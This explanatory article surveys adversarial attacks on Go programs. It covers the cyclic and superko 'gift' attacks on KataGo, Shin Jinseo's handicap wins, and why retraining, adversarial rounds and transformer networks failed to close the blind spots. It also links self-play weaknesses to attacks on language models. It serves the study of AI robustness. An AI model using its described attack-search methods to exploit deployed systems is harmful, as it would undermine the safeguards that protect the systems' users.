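The conditions heavily favoured Shin. He started each game with two handicap stones, which the Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报 values at about 17 points in *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). He had five hours a game, followed by a 30-second countdown, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not calculate during his turns. Observers still mostly expected him to lose, and KataGo had an overwhelming record against professionals at that handicap, according to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026).

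Shin lost the first game after KataGo's unusual opening upset his preparation. He won the second by 4.5 points and the third by 11.5. After the match, 이데일리's *AI 흉내보다 내 바둑 뒀다"...카타고 2연승 거둔 '인간 최강' 신진서* (2026) reported that he had played his own Go instead of imitating an AI.

In the second game, Shin played the Flying Dagger, a very complicated opening that Wang and colleagues list among the known weaknesses of Go programs. This may have been an exploit, but KataGo's developer had already added a large collection of the opening's variations to the training. According to 羊城晚报, Shin chose it because it settles a large part of the board early, which leaves KataGo less room to catch up. In the third game, he avoided fights and held on to his territory.

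The scores are also evidence against a cyclic attack. Shin began about 17 points ahead and finished with a smaller lead in both wins, so KataGo was gaining on him. Capturing a ring usually leads to a much larger win. On the attack's project website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, seven of the eight sample wins against KataGo at 4,096 visits are by more than 100 points. Shin seems to have won by playing very well with a head start. He is the best player in the world and needed two extra stones, whereas Pelrine could give KataGo nine and still win. However, Pelrine was playing an older version that had not yet trained against the attack.

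In August, Ke Jie, a Chinese champion who lost 3–0 to AlphaGo in 2017, said in a livestream that people can now beat the best Go programs by playing the fool. According to 三言财经's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), he said researchers had set a very weak AI against a strong one, and humans then found they could do the same. The player makes messy moves, and the program follows along and slowly gets into a hopeless position. Ke said this works even when the program gets nine extra stones.

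He was almost certainly describing the cyclic attack, and the research supports most of his account. But "messy" is misleading, because the attack's moves follow a plan even though they look foolish. Wang and colleagues tried programs that played at random, and these did badly even when KataGo had only 4 visits a move.

Ke added that he would certainly have beaten AlphaGo if he had known the trick in 2017. That is plausible, since similar programs have the weakness, but nobody has tested the trick on AlphaGo, which DeepMind never released. The trick also would not have guaranteed success in a three-game match. Even Pelrine, who had the adversary's games to study, lost one of his 15 games against JBXKata005.

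## Why do the blind spots persist, and can training remove them?

A beginner can learn in a minute to defend against the cyclic attack by capturing the small group inside the ring before the opponent captures the ring. KataGo's developer, David Wu, began training the program on such positions in December 2022, but in May 2024 new versions of the attack could still beat it.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested Wu's defence and two of their own: nine rounds of alternating attack and defence, and a program built on a different kind of neural network. Several members of the team had helped find the cyclic attack. They used the same method again, but started most adversaries from earlier ones instead of from random weights, which saved a lot of computing.

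None of the defences held. The compute column includes the training of any earlier adversary that the attacker started from.

| Victim | Attack | Attacker's compute, as a share of the victim's | Wins at 512 visits | Wins at 4,096 visits | Wins at 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 6% | 91% | – | – |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 13% | – | 65% | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic | 9% | – | 75% | 56% |
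| KataGo after nine rounds | Cyclic, last adversary of the nine rounds | 26% | – | 59% | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Cyclic, fresh adversary | 5% | 81% | 4% | – |
| Transformer program | Cyclic | 467% | – | – | 78% |

### Practising on known rings

Wu's defence changes the starting positions of some of KataGo's self-play games. At first, 0.08% of the games started from hand-written positions based on the original attack. The share grew to a few tenths of a percent as online players found other kinds of rings. KataGo plays both sides from these positions, so the network now trains on rings that are in danger.

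This worked very well against the original adversary. By May 2023, KataGo won 94.1% of 2,000 games against it even without search, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*. Tseng and colleagues report that the defended program later stopped losing to that adversary.

Fine-tuning the adversary then brought its win rate from 0% back to 92%, using 8% of the compute that had gone into the defence. Its strategy had barely changed. The 92% was presumably measured with little search, since the cyclic attacks in the table do worse at 4,096 visits. In February 2024, Wu added positions from the newest attacks to the training, but the May 2024 network still lost to another cyclic adversary, which built a larger, oblong ring.

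Each update of the attack also took little compute. Adapting the 2023 adversary to beat the May 2024 network took 293 GPU-days (a GPU-day is one graphics processor running for a day), less than 1% of the 41,511 GPU-days used to train that network. The 2023 adversary had itself taken 3,378 GPU-days, which brings the attack's total to 3,671.

Tseng and colleagues found something different when they started from a very early version of the original adversary, which had not yet learned to build rings. Against the December 2023 network, it learned what they call the gift attack. This attack depends on the superko rule, which forbids a move that would recreate an earlier position of the whole board. It works like this:

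1. The adversary sets up a position around one of its own dead groups.
2. KataGo needlessly plays a stone that lets the adversary capture two.
3. KataGo now needs to capture one stone back, but that would recreate the earlier position, so superko forbids it.
4. The adversary's dead group comes back to life.

A person would not offer the two stones. KataGo's input marks the moves that superko forbids, and offering the stones would gain nothing even without the rule. Superko rarely decides a game, so self-play probably did little to teach the network the exception. The attack gets weaker as KataGo searches more, as expected for a trap that takes only a few moves.

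### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Wu's positions could cover only known attacks, so Tseng and colleagues automated the search for new ones. In each round, they trained KataGo with 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the latest adversary and the rest against itself. They then froze KataGo and fine-tuned the adversary until it won most of its games again or reached its training limit.

Each time, KataGo soon won more than 95% of its games at 256 visits against the adversary it was training on, and with enough search it usually beat the older ones too. But new adversaries kept finding ways to beat it, always with a ring. The rings differed in size, in position and especially in the shape of the group inside them. A human player can use the same defence against all of them, but what KataGo learned from one did not carry over well to the next.

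The last adversary still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits. For a stricter test, Tseng and colleagues trained a new adversary that had not played the intermediate versions of KataGo. It started from the same early version that had led to the gift attack, but learned to build rings instead. After about 500 GPU-days it won over 60% of games at 256 visits, sooner than the original attack had learned to exploit the undefended network. With more training it won 81% at 512 visits.

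At 4,096 visits, however, it won only 4% of games and stopped improving. Another new adversary, which started from the finished original attack, also failed at high levels of search. The original attack had won 97% of games at 4,096 visits against the undefended KataGo, so the nine rounds made the program much harder for a new adversary to attack.

They also seem to have weakened its ordinary play somewhat. When both had 4,096 visits, the undefended network beat the hardened one in 66% of games.

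Blocking any one attack therefore takes little compute, but attempts to block the whole family have failed so far. The simulated runner likewise lost to new adversaries after retraining. Finding the attacks took 18 times as much compute as learning to resist them, which limited how many kinds of ring KataGo could practise against. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect a Go program fully, and that the best way to build one is to reduce the compute needed to find each attack.

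### Is the type of network to blame?

The Go programs that lost to the cyclic attack all use convolutional networks, although for the two whose code is secret this is only probable. Each layer of a convolutional network updates its description of every point on the board from nearby points, so information crosses the board in short steps. Wu suggested that such a network learns a local rule for judging whether a group is alive, and that the rule fails on larger groups. A ring of stones could plausibly break such a rule because information passed from stone to stone can travel all the way round, and the network might then count the same liberties twice.

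A vision transformer can relate any point on the board directly to any other. The team hoped this would help it cope better with rings, according to *Beyond the Board*, a summary by FAR AI, the research institute behind the study. They trained one from scratch through self-play. At 32,768 visits, it played at about the level of the best humans, and it won two of three games against professionals.

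The original adversary, which had never played this program, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. A fine-tuned version won 78% at 65,536 visits. The program also misjudged rings on boards as small as 11×11, so long distances can't be the only cause.

The attack used far more compute than training the victim did, mainly because the victim needed relatively little. Training the transformer took 563 GPU-days, while fine-tuning the adversary took about 409 on top of the 2,223 already used to train the original adversary. Despite this imbalance, the attack shows that convolutional networks are not the only cause of the blind spot, since the transformer, which doesn't use one, has the same blind spot.

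The type of network may still affect how bad the blind spot is. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* describes a design that alternates transformer blocks with the kind of blocks KataGo used. This design raised the win rate in full-size Go from 53.6% to 60.9% and handled circular patterns better. Tseng and colleagues describe it as more robust than a convolutional network of similar size, but still vulnerable to some cyclic positions.

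KataGo has since moved to transformers. The notes for its May 2026 release, *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS*, list experimental support for training them. Finished networks followed, and *Transformers are here*, an announcement from the Go analysis site AI Sensei, says that they misread complicated fights less often. There appears to be no published test of cyclic attacks on these networks. Better reading in ordinary fights is weak evidence that they read rings better, because the older networks were already superhuman in ordinary fights.

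### Is self-play to blame?

Because convolution can't be the only cause, Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely explanation. A program that only plays an equal opponent with the same habits has little reason to explore, and it can settle on a way of judging groups that works in nearly all of its own games. But the researchers are arguing by elimination, and they acknowledge that the fault could lie with deep learning more generally.

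Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, studied small games that a computer can solve exactly. They trained programs with the method of DeepMind's AlphaZero, which combines self-play and search much as KataGo does, and then checked every move against a perfect solver.

The two games were Connect Four and Chomp. In Chomp, players take turns choosing a square on a grid and removing it along with everything below and to its right. Whoever has to take the poisoned square in the top left corner loses. Square boards have a simple winning strategy, which is to take the square diagonally next to the poisoned one, leaving two equal arms, and then copy the opponent's moves from one arm to the other. In sample games on square boards, the programs found every winning move. On 9×10 and 10×11 boards, which have no such simple strategy, they played no perfect games out of 60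 on either board. They also played none out of 60 in Connect Four.

Kong and colleagues also found that self-play can train a network to misjudge positions. In 117 of 814 Connect Four positions that the solver scored as lost for the player to move, that player went on to win because the other copy failed to exploit the mistake. The value network learns from who won, so it would learn that these positions were good. Similarly, if neither copy of KataGo attacks a weak ring in Go, the ring survives and the network could learn that it was safe.

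Better training signals helped a lot in Chomp. When Kong and colleagues also trained the network on the solver's moves, it played 60 perfect games out of 60 on the 10×11 board and 34 out of 60 on the 9×10 board. The network type and search were unchanged, so the network could evidently represent a strategy that self-play had not taught it. But on the 10×11 board, it found a correct move in only 29 of 35 positions from random play. Its perfect results from the normal starting position therefore did not carry over to unfamiliar positions, which an adversary tries to reach. In Connect Four, the extra training reduced mistakes but produced no perfect games.

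This remedy isn't available for full-size Go because nobody has a perfect solver for it. Kong and colleagues also measured perfect play rather than resistance to attack. The two differ because a program can make mistakes that no simple opponent can exploit.

### A rule that networks struggle to learn

In *Impartial Games*, Zhou and Riis (2022) distinguish two kinds of mastery. A "champion" wins from the normal starting position, perhaps by steering the game towards positions it handles well. An "expert" finds the best move in every position that legal play can reach. KataGo is close to a champion against normal opponents, but the cyclic attack shows that it is not an expert.

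They tested the difference with Nim, a game with heaps of counters. On each turn, a player removes any number of counters from one heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. A simple rule gives the winner of any position. Write each heap as a sum of fours, twos and ones, and count how often each appears. For heaps of 3, 4 and 5:

| Heap | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
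| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 2 | 1 | 2 |

If every total is even, the player to move loses against perfect play. Otherwise, that player can win by making every total even. Here the total for twos is odd, so the first player should take two counters from the heap of 3. This leaves 1, 4 and 5, with totals of 2, 0 and 2. Any reply changes exactly one heap, which makes at least one total odd, and the first player can then make them all even again. An empty table has only even totals, so the first player eventually takes the last counter.

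The rule requires an exact count of every heap. Someone who could see heaps of 4 and 5 but not the third could not tell who was winning, because the player to move loses if the hidden heap is 1 and wins if it is 3. In Go and chess, seeing most of the board usually gives a fair idea of who is ahead, so a network can learn a lot from partial clues.

Zhou and Riis trained an AlphaZero-style program on Nim. With five heaps, its value network correctly judged 90% of positions as won or lost. With six heaps the figure was a little over 60%, and with seven it was about 50%, no better than guessing. Although the seven-heap program did not learn to tell won positions from lost ones, its rating against its own earlier versions rose for about 420 rounds of training before levelling off.

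This doesn't explain the cyclic attack, since judging a ring doesn't depend on whether a count is odd or even. Zhou and Riis mainly blame neural networks' difficulty with odd-and-even rules rather than self-play itself. Their program was also small and searched only 100 steps per move when playing with seven heaps.

But they also found a blind spot in a much stronger program, Leela Chess Zero. In a game against Stockfish 12, Leela had a forced checkmate in five moves and missed it, even after searching more than a million positions. A traditional chess program would find the checkmate almost at once.

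### Would more varied opponents help?

If copies of the same program share the same blind spots, training against a mixture of opponents might expose them. Czempin and Gleave tried this in their simple games and found that attackers needed more training to beat programs that had trained against a larger population of opponents.

The *Street Fighter II* experiments by Li and colleagues are less encouraging. Their most elaborate method was league training, which DeepMind had used for the strategy game *StarCraft II*. A main agent plays against its own past versions and against "exploiters", agents trained to find weaknesses in the main agent or in the rest of the league.

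League training produced much stronger players, but they were almost as easy to exploit. The best left-hand agent had an Elo rating of 1682, compared with 1082 for the best one from a simpler method in which two agents trained against each other. A 600-point gap means that the higher-rated player should win about 97% of games, though the league agent had also trained for 14 times as many steps. Opponents trained to exploit these agents won 94% of games against the league agent and 96% against the other. The agent that was hardest to exploit came from a method that keeps adding new counter-strategies to a growing population, and it still lost most of its games.

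These agents were far from superhuman, so the results may not carry over to a program like KataGo. Tseng and colleagues still list population methods among the promising options. They also mention DeepNash, DeepMind's program for the board game *Stratego*, which aims for a strategy no opponent can exploit. They did not try either in Go. Another suggestion is to keep updating the victim while the attacker is still learning, so the attacker never has a fixed target.

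### From Go to other AI systems

Tseng and colleagues argue that if simple defences fail in Go, they will probably fail in harder settings too. Defence should be easier in Go because the programs are far better on average than any human, and because an attacker can only make legal moves, whereas someone attacking a language model can type almost anything. Playing well and resisting exploitation should not conflict in a game with one winner and one loser. The defenders also knew exactly which attack they had to stop.

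The third advantage holds in theory, but the hardened KataGo got weaker at normal Go. Longer training might have restored its lost strength.

Go could also be an unusually hard case to defend. Losing one large group usually loses the game, while many other systems can recover from a single error or pass a doubtful case to a person. The attackers had unlimited practice against a frozen copy of the program, and the operator of an online service can restrict such practice. If self-play is the main cause, systems that learn mostly from human examples may not have the same kind of blind spot. They are still open to attack, though. Tseng and colleagues point out that image classifiers and language models also fail badly on inputs designed to mislead them.
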